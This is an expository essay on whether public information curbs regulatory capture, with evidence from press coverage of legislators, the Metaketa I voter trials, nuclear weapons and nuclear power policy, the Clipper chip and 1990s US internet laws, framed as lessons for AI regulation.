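State legislatures get much less attention than Congress. *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures* (Myers 2025) applied the same method to 98 chambers from 2000 to 2022 and checked it against nearly a million newspaper articles. In a 2018 survey, only 10% of people could name their state legislator, and a one standard deviation increase in congruence raised that by 2.9 percentage points. Legislators with that much more congruence missed 8% fewer votes and sponsored about two more bills. Where coverage was stronger, moderate candidates did better at the polls, and legislators who narrowly won their seats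 voted in a slightly less partisan way.

Coverage also made legislators harder to remove. Winning a seat was worth about 4 percentage points to a party at the next election, and one standard deviation more congruence added another point. Voters may have been rewarding good work or just recognising the name. Myers doesn't claim to know whether voters were better off overall, or why coverage changed what legislators did. Coverage might have helped voters choose better candidates, which would require most voters to know something. It could also have worked without most voters knowing anything, if legislators feared bad publicity or learned from newspapers what their constituents wanted.

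Neither study measured capture. A legislator who turns up, sponsors bills and brings home federal money may still vote for whatever an industry asks on matters the local paper ignores.

### Six trials that changed few votes

The American studies assume that the two maps are unrelated. Randomised trials don't need this assumption, because the researchers decide who gets the information. By the 2010s several trials had tested whether telling voters about politicians' records changed how they voted, with mixed results. They used different methods, and journals were more likely to publish trials that found an effect.

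To get a clearer answer, the research network Evidence in Governance and Politics coordinated seven trials, known together as Metaketa I. The teams agreed on common measures, registered their analysis in advance and committed to publishing whatever they found. The trial in India never went ahead. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the other six, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico.

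In the two months before an election, the teams gave individual voters a flyer, text message or video about politicians or their parties. In Benin, voters learned how active their local member of the national assembly had been compared with others. In Brazil, they learned whether auditors had rejected the mayor's accounts. The researchers expected the incumbent to gain votes when the news was better than voters had believed, and to lose votes when it was worse.

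| News for the voter | Change in support for the incumbent (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | +0.62 | −1.95 to +3.19 |
| Worse than expected | +0.36 | −2.80 to +3.51 |

The two estimates draw on about 24,000 observations in all. Neither is distinguishable from zero, and the second is in the opposite direction from the one expected. Dunning and colleagues reran the analysis in nearly 19,000 ways, varying decisions that their plan had left open or that they had made later, and found a significant effect on votes in fewer than 1% of them. Turnout hardly changed either.

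What the voters believed beforehand had almost no relation to politicians' actual records, so they had plenty to learn. But on average the information did not change their opinion of how honest or hard-working the politicians were, and in some of the trials many people had trouble understanding it. Voters can also learn without changing their votes. *The risks and rewards of voter information campaigns*, a review by J-PAL, a network that runs randomised trials, describes a separate experiment in Sierra Leone. Radio reports on candidates' policies and screenings of candidates' debates both raised voters' knowledge, but only the debates changed their votes.

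Politicians can also counteract the information. *Information and electoral accountability* (2019), a brief from the International Growth Centre, cites a study in the Philippines in which politicians bought more votes when information about their performance disappointed voters, cancelling out the information's effect. Dunning and colleagues saw some signs in their trials that politicians tried to undermine bad news, but information had no detectable effect even where politicians didn't try.

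The result rules out large swings better than small ones. The six trials together had an 80% chance of detecting a change in about five votes out of every hundred. In the earlier worked example of informed votes against campaign money, a party could change its position on an industry's rule to avoid losing half a percent of informed voters. Metaketa I could not have reliably detected a swing that small.

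Dunning and colleagues also looked for conditions in which information might work better. Three of the teams gave some voters the information in public, so that neighbours knew what their neighbours had heard. Good news shared this way had a large effect on votes, though mostly because of one trial, and bad news had no effect. In Benin, information worked better when the team explained why legislators' work mattered to voters and spread the message across several villages. Dunning and colleagues think much larger campaigns might also succeed. These possibilities need further testing, since the six trials were designed mainly to test the standard campaign.

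### Why information worked in some places

The studies in Uganda and the United States measured what officials did, while Metaketa I measured how people voted. Officials may behave better because they expect someone to notice, even if few votes change, but that would require the information to reach people before the officials act. Ugandan newspapers printed the grant figures month after month, and an American newspaper covers its local member between elections. A flyer that arrives a few weeks before polling day describes decisions that a politician has already made, perhaps without knowing that researchers would publicise them.

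Repetition may matter for voters as well, because they weigh a single message against everything else they know about a candidate. No trial in Metaketa I compared one message with years of coverage, so this is a guess. Sustained information may also lose its effect over time. Hubbard cites signs that Ugandans paid less attention to the published figures after the first few years.

The information given to people in Uganda was also much easier to use than the information given to voters in Benin. In 2001 a Ugandan school was entitled to 5,000 shillings for each pupil in the first three grades and 8,100 for each pupil in the next four. A head teacher with 300 younger pupils and 200 older ones could calculate that the school was due 3.12 million shillings for the year. If only 2 million arrived, 1.12 million was missing, and the newspaper showed whether the government had sent the district its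 money. A voter in Benin who learned that her representative was less active than most had to decide whether activity in the assembly was a good measure of his work, whether his opponent would do better, and whether any of this outweighed her other reasons for supporting him.

The head teacher also knew where to complain. The district office held the money, and the central government wanted it to reach the schools. A voter could respond only by voting for someone else, alongside thousands of others who might not have seen the flyer.

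Having somewhere to complain was not always enough, even in Uganda. A World Bank evaluation of a related grant for school buildings, which Hubbard cites, found that publishing information worked only in communities "literate and assertive enough to act when abuse was revealed". Officials could buy off very poor communities. Another report he cites described respected head teachers, the people best placed to raise the alarm, who kept misusing grant money, often together with district officials. Giving these head teachers more information would not have stopped the abuse.

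These explanations fit the pattern of results, but no experiment has separately varied duration, content and the chance to complain. The studies also differed in their countries, officials and outcomes, so we can't tell how much each of the three factors contributed.

### From local officials to national technology policy

The Ugandan case may overstate what information can do about national rules on technology, because the central government was on the schools' side. It had discovered the missing money, published the figures and changed how it paid the grants. If an industry has captured a national regulator or legislature, the captured body may be the one that would have to publish the evidence and correct the problem. Courts, opposition parties or state governments might do this instead, but the Ugandan study provides no evidence on how well they would do it.

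Evidence from legislators is closer to national policy, since members of the US House make national law. Snyder and Strömberg suggest that their findings may extend from places to issues. For example, politicians might work harder for environmentalists if the media covered the environment more. They didn't test this, but Myers cites a 2024 working paper by Michael Auslen that comes closer to a test. Auslen found that state legislators with more local coverage were more likely to vote as their districts wished on abortion, same-sex marriage, gun control, Medicaid expansion and the minimum wage. Most voters can form a view on those questions without much study. Far fewer have a view on how a regulator should test an AI model before its release, so legislators would have little district opinion to follow.

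Well-informed voters can also want what their local industry wants. Snyder and Strömberg's example of a closely watched member of Congress is Jack Brooks of Texas, who testified before committees 14 times in 1994, once asking for public works money for his district, which had six major ports and one of the country's largest complexes of oil and chemical plants. His constituents and those firms could both benefit, at the expense of taxpayers elsewhere. A member whose district depends on chip factories or data centres might respond to close local coverage by defending the companies that own them.

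The disappointing results of the Metaketa I trials also don't apply neatly to a national argument about technology. The trials tested brief, private messages about individual politicians in lower-income democracies. A national argument can last for years and reach people through many channels at once, and Dunning and colleagues could not test anything on that scale. But their finding counts against the idea that a leaflet or short video about who is making AI policy would, by itself, change many votes.

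The Ugandan approach would transfer best to technology policies that promise particular people something they can count. Suppose a state gives a data centre a tax break in return for 200 local jobs. A newspaper can print the number of jobs each year, and residents can complain about any shortfall to the officials who signed the agreement. A rule requiring developers to take "reasonable" precautions against catastrophic misuse gives people nothing similar to count. If a regulator quietly accepts weaker precautions, no household receives less than it was owed, and the public may learn of the change only after something has gone wrong.

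## Nuclear weapons testing and nuclear power

Nobody can see or smell radiation, and the United States government kept most nuclear research secret for years after the Second World War. Ordinary people could not check a bomb test or a reactor as easily as a Ugandan school grant. Even so, critics of American nuclear policy won changes in 1946, 1963 and 1974, when most of the public knew little about the technology.

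### The atomic scientists, 1945–46

In October 1945, two months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Harry Truman asked Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped to draft. The bill would have created a commission with broad powers over nuclear research, allowed military officers to run it, and set heavy penalties for researchers who disclosed too much. Its opponents feared that the army, which had run the wartime bomb project, would keep control of a new state power with little outside supervision. Capture by industry was not yet the danger because no nuclear industry existed.

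Representative Andrew May's committee gave the bill one day of hearings and heard from its supporters. Many of the younger scientists who had worked on the bomb objected. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes how they formed groups in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, called on legislators, wrote for newspapers and urged the public to send letters and telegrams. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large federation of trade unions among their allies. May agreed to a second day of hearings. Truman began to withdraw his support in November, and by December the Senate would not discuss the bill.

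At first, the country's most senior physicists supported the bill. J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who all advised the government, signed a telegram endorsing it. Drueding attributes the split among scientists partly to their different experiences during the war. In Chicago and Oak Ridge, the army had kept researchers from discussing their work even with colleagues, and they expected the bill to make such rules permanent. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had let scientists talk freely inside the laboratory, and they were more willing to trust him when he said he was working to improve the bill. The bill's fiercest critics therefore had technical knowledge and also knew from experience what military control would mean for research.

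Senator Brien McMahon then led a special committee, whose members took lessons in nuclear physics from the scientists. He introduced a bill for a commission of five full-time civilians. Letters to Congress in favour of the bill dwindled almost overnight in February 1946, when news broke that a spy ring in Canada had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with access to all the commission's business. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, won the backing of the army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, and got Vandenberg to limit the board to military uses. The House added 71 amendments, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped the one that would have put the military on the commission. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

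By then, 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, according to Eberhart (2020), a reprint of an article written soon after the surveys of summer 1946. But few knew much about nuclear policy or ranked it highly. In October 1945, the month the May–Johnson bill ran into trouble, pollsters asked what the country's most important problem would be over the next year. Jobs were named by 42% and strikes by 32%. Controlling the atom ranked below food shortages, which 2% named.

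So a small group of intermediaries, rather than an informed electorate, defeated the bill. The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* says the group had nearly 2,500 members by 1948 and was instrumental in passing the new Act. These scientists had advantages that few campaigners share. The public was in awe of them, and legislators could hardly understand the subject without their help. They had also found a question that people could answer without knowing any physics: whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge.

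They won less than they wanted. The Act gave the government a monopoly on nuclear materials and the plants that made them. Mazuzan and Walker (1984) observe in *Controlling the Atom* that some of the monopoly's champions were among the most conservative members of Congress, who had spent their careers opposing big government. The Act also created a new category of secret information, and deliberately leaking it could carry the death penalty. A single congressional committee received authority over everything nuclear. The army had lost control to a small circle of civilians, whose actions outsiders would find hard to check.

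### Baby teeth and the test ban

By the late 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were testing hydrogen bombs in the open air, and fallout was getting into food. Strontium-90 was one of the isotopes that most worried scientists. Because it behaves chemically like calcium, it passes from rain to grass, then into cows' milk and children's bones. The US Public Health Service tested milk from five cities and reported in 1958 that St. Louis's milk had the most strontium-90, though at a level it considered safe.

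That spring, scientists and residents founded the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information. One of the founders, the biologist Barry Commoner, wanted to supply facts about fallout "so that people can decide for themselves" on policy. Friedlander, who served on the committee, recalls in *From Alamogordo to the Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* that members gave talks, published a newsletter and testified to Congress. The committee itself took no side on whether testing should stop. The scientists of 1945 had claimed authority on nuclear politics as well as physics. Commoner's committee more modestly held that scientists could measure how much strontium-90 a child had absorbed, but were no better placed than anyone else to judge whether the military value of a test justified that exposure.

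This neutrality had limits. Commoner and another leading member, the physicist Edward Condon, had helped draft a petition against testing that 9,235 scientists signed. The committee had also chosen a subject on which new facts were likely to favor one side. Its restraint still seems to have been useful. In *Containing the Atom*, the historian J. Samuel Walker (1992) notes that even supporters of nuclear power took the committee seriously, partly because of its tone but mostly because respected scientists and doctors belonged to it.

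The committee began its best-known project, the Baby Tooth Survey, in December 1958. The biochemist Herman Kalckar had pointed out in the journal *Nature* that milk teeth could record fallout. The front teeth take up strontium-90 as they form, around the time of birth, and change much less than bone does afterwards. Children lose them at about seven, so teeth shed in 1958 recorded exposure in about 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb tests. Those teeth could provide a baseline only if someone collected them soon.

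Volunteers, most of them women, distributed forms through schools, libraries and dentists' surgeries, and sent each child a badge that read "I gave my tooth to science". According to a booklet by the Committee for Nuclear Information, they collected 10,000 teeth in a single month in 1960. By the end of the decade they had about 300,000. Dentists examined the teeth, volunteers sorted them by year of birth, and a laboratory measured the strontium-90 in pooled batches. The Public Health Service granted \$197,454 for laboratory work, so one federal agency was funding research that might count against another's weapons programme.

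The first results, published in November 1961, showed much more strontium-90 in the teeth of children born in 1954 than in those of children born in 1951. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* puts the mid-1960s peak at fifty times the 1950 level. The survey showed how much children had absorbed, but not how many would fall ill because of it. Parents couldn't learn their own child's level either, because the laboratory mixed the teeth. But the results gave parents proof that fallout had reached children like theirs, at a time when official statements emphasized how small the danger was.

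Popular accounts give the survey a lot of credit for ending open-air nuclear tests. The Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that it probably contributed to President Eisenhower's temporary halt to testing. This is impossible, because the halt began at the end of October 1958 and the survey didn't begin until December. The Appendix credits the survey with persuading President John F. Kennedy to sign the 1963 test ban treaty. Its evidence is that Eric Reiss, whose wife Louise had directed the survey, described the findings to Congress that year, and that their son remembered Kennedy phoning Louise about them. Even if the son remembered correctly, the call doesn't show that Kennedy would have acted differently without the survey.

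Diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958 but could not agree on inspections. Western governments wanted inspectors inside the Soviet Union to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, and Soviet leaders would not accept as many visits as the West demanded. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both sides and gave them a reason to seek an agreement. The following summer they avoided the inspection problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

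The treaty thus banned the tests that spread most of the fallout, which were also the tests that each side could detect from a distance. We would expect these terms if public fear of fallout had shaped the treaty, but negotiators who cared only about detecting violations would have written much the same ones, so we can't tell from the text which motive mattered more.

Fear of fallout probably helped the treaty by making a partial ban popular and worth having. The survey was only one source of that fear. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 had sickened people in the Marshall Islands and caused an international outcry years before the St. Louis survey began collecting teeth. The survey seems to deserve a small share of the credit, and public concern about fallout a larger one. The treaty did less than many campaigners had hoped. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963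 than before, but underground, where they put far less strontium-90 into milk and drew much less protest.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and its allies

The civilian commission that the scientists had fought for became a target of the next campaign. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote a private nuclear power industry and to regulate its safety. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, oversaw the AEC. Both chambers sent the committee all nuclear legislation and usually passed what it recommended. Walker quotes two observers who wrote that it "was Congress as far as atomic-energy matters were concerned". The AEC, the Joint Committee, the reactor makers and the power companies all agreed that the country needed more reactors. Together they formed a policy subsystem, a small and stable circle that makes policy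 on one subject.

It is less clear whether the industry had captured the AEC. Walker, who wrote his history as an employee of the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work, finds evidence on both sides. The AEC's staff kept reactors out of big cities and blocked two in California because of earthquake risk, despite bitter complaints from power companies. But the AEC also updated an earlier study of the worst possible reactor accidents, withheld the results and then denied that the update existed, because it feared the results would turn people against nuclear power. Carpenter and Moss would ask whether the industry had caused such decisions. Congress had ordered the AEC to promote reactors and the AEC's leaders sincerely believed in them, so the leaders may have needed little persuading. This looks more like Kwak's cultural capture than like buying favours.

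The AEC and the industry thought that opposition came from ignorance, so they made films, booklets and school exhibits to educate the public. The AEC also replaced alarming technical terms, changing "maximum credible accident", for instance, to "design basis accident". The president of the American Nuclear Society suggested a national contest for high school students to design a friendly symbol called "Able Atom".

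At first this seemed to work. In a 1965 poll, 60.5% of people in Buchanan, New York, which already had a reactor, viewed nuclear power favourably. So did 60% in Philadelphia, which had had some public information programmes, but only 45.3% in Atlanta, which had had neither. A trade magazine concluded that "familiarity breeds confidence". The poll could not establish this, since the three places differed in many other ways, and people in a town with a reactor may also value the jobs. Support for a plant in one's own area later fell, from 62% in a 1967 national survey to 44% in a similar one published in early 1971, despite hundreds of speeches and a much larger campaign. A lawyer for the Joint Committee guessed that these efforts had reached very few people.

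The campaign also shows that it is possible to teach technical literacy while withholding political knowledge. A pupil who watched the films could learn how fission heats water and turns a turbine, but not that the agency vouching for the reactor was also responsible for promoting it, or that the agency was keeping back a study of what might happen if the reactor failed.

### How the circle broke up

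Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, use nuclear power as their main example of how a policy subsystem forms and collapses. Officials and firms build a subsystem when enthusiasm for a technology is high and hardly anyone else asks for a say. It can last for decades while the public image of the technology stays favourable. Once critics make a different image prominent, politicians outside the subsystem have a reason to take up the subject. Each new committee, court or agency that gets involved gives critics another venue, which produces more criticism and attracts more politicians. Policy that has barely moved for years can then change quickly.

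To test the idea, the two political scientists classified magazine articles on nuclear power as favourable or unfavourable and counted hearings in Congress. Their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) reports that coverage turned from mostly favourable to mostly unfavourable in the late 1960s. Congressional hearings became more frequent and more critical, and committees other than the Joint Committee held many of them. The change in tone therefore came early in the break-up, about a decade before the accident at Three Mile Island.

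This timing supports their account but doesn't prove that coverage caused the rest. Power companies ordered many reactors from 1966 onwards, which brought plants to communities that had never had to consider them. That could have produced both the hostile articles and the hearings. The tone of magazines is also a poor guide to public opinion. Baumgartner and Jones write that Americans were "firmly convinced" by the mid-1970s that nuclear power was dangerous, but polls during most of the decade found more people for it than against.

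Walker's history traces the new picture of nuclear power to two books published in 1969 and their advertising. Sheldon Novick, who had worked with the St. Louis committee, wrote *The Careless Atom*. He did not oppose nuclear power in principle and asked mainly for more public debate about its risks, but his publisher ran an advertisement announcing that the Hiroshima bomb was "alive-and ticking" at a reactor site near New York. The second book argued for giving up nuclear power altogether, and its advertisements showed a mushroom cloud. Both books acknowledged that an ordinary power reactor could not explode like a bomb, but many readers of the advertisements must have thought otherwise.

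Criticism also came from two scientists whom the AEC paid, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin of its Livermore weapons laboratory. From 1969 they argued that the radiation AEC rules allowed could cause thousands of extra cancer deaths a year. The AEC rejected their estimate, which assumed that the whole population would receive the permitted dose. Reactors actually released far less radiation than the rules allowed, so the two scientists probably exaggerated the harm reactors were doing. But they drew attention to a limit that was higher than it needed to be, since plants could easily stay far below it. In June 1971 the AEC proposed much stricter design targets for emissions.

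The critics had some help from within the elite. The president of the mineworkers' union attacked reactors on behalf of coal, and members of Congress from coal districts demanded an investigation. Walker also thinks the Vietnam War had made people less willing to believe government experts of any kind. In October 1969 a congressman from New York introduced a bill to take safety regulation away from the AEC. The bill failed, but a few years earlier the Joint Committee would hardly have had to worry about such a challenge.

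### Calvert Cliffs and emergency cooling

Public criticism became much harder to ignore once critics had a law to enforce. In the 1950s a trade union sued to stop the AEC from letting a company build an experimental reactor near Detroit, a project about which the AEC's own safety advisers had expressed doubts. The Supreme Court sided with the AEC in 1961. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, improved critics' chances by requiring federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions.

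The AEC read the Act as narrowly as it could. For anything other than radiation, it planned to accept other agencies' standards without checking whether they were adequate. It also put off considering some effects until March 1971. Environmental groups challenged these rules in a case about two reactors under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. Their lawyer, Anthony Roisman, was 32 and had little experience in environmental law.

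In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled against the AEC on every important point. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the agency's "crabbed interpretation" of the Act "makes a mockery" of it. The court required the AEC to examine the environmental costs of each plant itself and weigh them against the benefits. The decision affected 60 cases involving 83 reactors, and licensing more or less stopped while the staff rewrote the rules.

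Roisman won because the AEC had not followed the required procedure. The judges did not find that the Calvert Cliffs plants were dangerous, and two expert reviews in Maryland had concluded that the plants would probably do the bay little harm. Roisman did not have to persuade the public, or even the judges, that his clients were right about the science.

A dispute about emergency cooling did depend on the science. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the emergency water escaped through the break instead of cooling the core. The AEC hurriedly issued interim rules in June 1971, which Walker thinks it did largely to keep the uncertainty from discouraging the industry.

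Local groups challenged the rules, and the AEC agreed to hold a national hearing, which ran from January 1972 into 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded by academics in Massachusetts, questioned the AEC's witnesses on the local groups' behalf. Several of the agency's own experts testified that they doubted the rules were adequate, and at the end of 1973 the AEC made the rules stricter. The people who best understood the problem already worked for the agency or its laboratories, but their doubts got on the record only when outsiders who knew what to ask questioned them at a hearing.

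Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. In January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency took over research and promotion. The Joint Committee lost its powers in 1977. The split came more than four years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, so this reform did not require an American reactor disaster.

President Richard Nixon wanted a single agency for energy research, and the oil embargo of late 1973 made the matter urgent. Critics had already embarrassed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) over its dual role of promoting and regulating nuclear power, and splitting off the regulators addressed that problem. Without the energy crisis, though, Congress might have left the AEC alone for several more years. After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's old promotional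 outlook survived in the new regulator, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

Most citizens could have explained little of this. Even in California, where a measure to restrict nuclear power was on the ballot in 1976, many voters knew little about the subject. A few hundred scientists, lawyers and organisers probably understood both how a reactor could fail and which procedure the AEC had neglected. The broader public's growing unease made it riskier for politicians to defend the AEC and gave these specialists an audience.

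### Japan before Fukushima

Japan kept promotion and regulation together for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, which concluded in July 2012 that the industry had captured its regulators.

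The commission had evidence of intent and action as well as the result, which is more than most allegations of capture have. The regulator and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power to it. TEPCO worried that stricter rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, and the power companies' federation lobbied against such rules. The regulator had less expertise than the companies and did not force them to act.

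Japan had educated citizens, and people there did worry about nuclear power. Residents near nuclear plants sued repeatedly, but before 2011 they won only two rulings against reactors, and higher courts overturned both. In 2002 the public learned that TEPCO had falsified inspection records for years. The company had to shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks, but the safety agency stayed inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so the basic conflict of interest remained.

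The authorities also did much of the teaching. In the 1970s Sweden paid for study circles in which people discussed energy among themselves, but Japan's government relied more on persuasion. School readers it issued in 2010 described nuclear plants as able to withstand large earthquakes and tsunamis. In 2007 the country's safety agency asked a power company to get residents to pose friendly questions at a public meeting about one of the company's plants. Residents who attended to learn about the plant would have come away with a false idea of what their neighbours thought.

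After Fukushima, Japan finally set up a regulator outside the ministry, and huge crowds demonstrated against nuclear power in the summer of 2012. But that December, voters gave a landslide to the Liberal Democratic Party, which had built up the industry and was friendlier to it than its main rivals were. Many of these voters presumably disliked nuclear power but cared more about the economy.

American critics could make a court examine the AEC's procedures and could question its engineers in public. Japanese critics had much less success in getting an official body to act on their objections. That may explain why the United States separated nuclear regulation from promotion before a major accident and Japan did so only afterwards. But other differences could also explain it. Japan imports nearly all its fuel and had no strong coal industry to oppose reactors, and a single party had governed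 for most of the half-century before its accident. Two countries are too few to show which difference mattered.

### Did public alarm go too far?

Supporters of nuclear power have long argued that the American public replaced an overly friendly regulator with an overly strict one. When the Calvert Cliffs ruling held up a nearly finished reactor near New York, an executive at its owner complained that the company would have to keep running older plants that did much more environmental damage. He had an interest in saying so, but air pollution from coal does kill many people every year, whereas a normally working reactor releases very little radiation. Power companies later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and the country went on burning coal. On this view, people had learned enough about reactors to fear them without learning how they compared with coal.

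Defenders of public pressure can answer that it caused only part of the damage. Walker cites a study of delays up to 1970 which found that construction and labour problems, licensing backlogs and late deliveries of reactor vessels all mattered more than protest. Orders collapsed in the mid-1970s partly because electricity demand grew more slowly than power companies had forecast and borrowing became more expensive. Walker also thinks the AEC could have avoided much of the disruption after Calvert Cliffs by complying fully with the environmental law from the start. The Army Corps of Engineers had been much more willing to comply.

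This answer is weaker for later years. Regulators kept changing the safety rules, especially after Three Mile Island, and builders had to redo finished work. Some of those changes prevented accidents and some probably cost more than they were worth. People still disagree about the proportions. An industry that loses business to excessive rules has not captured anything, but the rules can still leave the public worse off.

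Yet the AEC's secrecy may have contributed to the alarm that its supporters deplored. Because the agency had denied that its own accident study existed, it was badly placed to reassure people about the risks that really were small. If it had published the study and admitted its experts' doubts about emergency cooling, some people would have turned against reactors sooner, but others might have believed it when it said that the plants at Calvert Cliffs would do the bay little harm.

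## The early internet

American internet policy allows a closer comparison than the nuclear histories of the United States and Japan. Between 1993 and 2017 the federal government made several decisions about the same technology, while public attention ranged from almost none to millions of messages. The comparison is still imperfect, because only about 14% of American adults were online in 1995 and some of the companies involved grew from start-ups into giants.

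### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 President Bill Clinton's administration proposed an encryption chip for telephones, called Clipper, with versions for computers to follow. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Under the plan, known as key escrow, federal agencies would keep a copy of every chip's key and release it to police who had a court order. As in the 1945 dispute over nuclear research, critics feared that the government would gain a new power with weak outside checks.

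The government could not stop Americans from using other encryption at home, but it could restrict exports. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains that the law treated encryption as a munition and that companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. Companies would be free to export products with Clipper's back door.

Most of the active opposition came from people who worked with computers. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, circulated an electronic petition that roughly 50,000 people signed. In a Time/CNN poll in March 1994, 80% of Americans surveyed also opposed Clipper after hearing what it was, though there is little sign that many would have changed their vote over it.

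Matt Blaze was then a young researcher at AT&T, the only company to make a full product with the chip. He wanted to know what stopped people from using the encryption while keeping the police out. Before each conversation, a chip sent a 128-bit block. Of these bits, 32 identified the chip, 80 held the conversation's key in scrambled form, and 16 were a checksum, a short number that showed whether the block matched the conversation. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid block. But it could not check the other chip's identity or the scrambled key, so it relied on the checksum alone.

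A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze found that he could feed made-up blocks to a chip until one passed, which took about that many tries. The two chips would then encrypt the conversation, and police who intercepted the block would learn nothing from it.

The New York Times reported the flaw at the top of its front page. Stewart Baker, a former top lawyer at the National Security Agency (NSA), which designed the system, later complained that the press had distorted the story. *A history of backdoors* (2015) quotes him pointing out that Blaze's paper did not question the security the chip gave its users. That is true, but the flaw undermined the government's reason for wanting the chip. Blaze thinks the plan would have failed anyway. A database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves, and Clipper required special hardware when software could do the same job for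 almost nothing.

For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 officials, executives, academics and campaigners who had been involved, to find out what ended the policy. Most gave the software industry the largest share of the credit. Microsoft and its allies had argued that foreign customers would not buy products if the American government held the keys. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, recalled that officials also heard the privacy arguments but were more receptive to the industry's. One of the 11, Richard George of the NSA, instead credited court rulings against the export rules and public anger about privacy.

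These are the recollections of a few people, more than 20 years later, and some had reputations to protect. It is also hard to separate the companies' role from the campaigners'. Industry helped to fund the organisation that coordinated an influential technical report on the risks of key escrow. Baker said that technology firms had long supported civil liberties groups for their own business reasons. He thought that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins", but that privacy groups are much weaker on their own.

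But the industry's argument depended on foreign customers knowing who held the keys, since otherwise they would have had no reason to avoid the products. They didn't need to know how the encryption worked. Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected to the American plan on civil liberties grounds, and by late 1997 it had no prospect of becoming an international standard. Political knowledge abroad therefore probably helped defeat Clipper, because it threatened American companies' sales.

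The administration gave up on key escrow, and by the end of the decade it had relaxed the export rules so that ordinary products could include strong encryption. But documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a secret programme to weaken commercial encryption, and one suggested that it had begun around 2000. Jarvis and Martin think the agency may have invested more in covert methods because it had lost the public argument. If so, the critics defeated the public policy, but a similar effort continued in secret, where nobody could object to it.

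### Two laws that few people followed

Congress passed the Telecommunications Act in February 1996 by 414 votes to 16 in the House and 91 to 5 in the Senate. It was the biggest change to American communications law since 1934, but few people outside the affected industries followed the details.

Much of the Act settled disputes between companies. Local telephone companies wanted to sell long-distance calls, and the long-distance companies wanted to keep them out until they opened their local networks to competitors. Congress let the local companies in once they met a checklist of 14 conditions. Broadcasters got longer licences and looser limits on ownership. Congress abolished the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own, and within a few years Clear Channel grew from about 40 stations to more than 1,200. The Act also steered new digital television channels to existing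 broadcasters without an auction, which by some estimates could have raised as much as $70 billion.

It is easier to see who gained from these provisions than who wrote them, and Carpenter and Moss would not accept the gains alone as proof of capture. But the public was poorly placed to object. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Craig Hertzman later compared newspapers' coverage of the Act and found that papers whose owners stood to profit from looser limits on television ownership reported less about the drawbacks.

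One part of the Act did cause a public fight. Senator James Exon had added a ban on making "indecent" material available to children online, and many websites turned their pages black for two days after Clinton signed the Act. Civil liberties groups sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1997. Far fewer people noticed a provision by two members of the House, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, though it has probably shaped the internet more than Exon's ban did.

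The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 got even less attention. *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) reports that powerful industries had long negotiated American copyright law among themselves, mostly without users, and Congress then enacted the result. In 1995 a government working group had proposed stricter rules for the internet. The Clinton administration pursued similar rules in treaty negotiations in Geneva, then asked Congress for a law to carry out the treaties. The Senate passed its version 99 to 0.

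Most of the groups in the bargaining got something. Film studios and record companies won a ban on breaking the digital locks that protect copyrighted works. Telephone companies avoided any duty to police what passed through their networks. Web hosts and search engines had to remove specific material when a copyright owner complained, but they didn't have to look for it or block whole sites. Libraries, which also had lobbyists, won some narrow exemptions. But makers of video recorders had to build in a copy-protection technology owned by a company called Macrovision.

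Jessica Litman, a law professor, recalled in her Senate testimony, *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act at 22* (2020), that she had attended many of the hearings and talked to lobbyists on both sides of the bargaining. Danny Reviews' *Digital Copyright*, a review of her book on the subject, quotes her calling the Act "long, internally inconsistent, difficult even for copyright experts to parse". Her main objection was that it imposed new liability on ordinary citizens, who had played little part in writing it.

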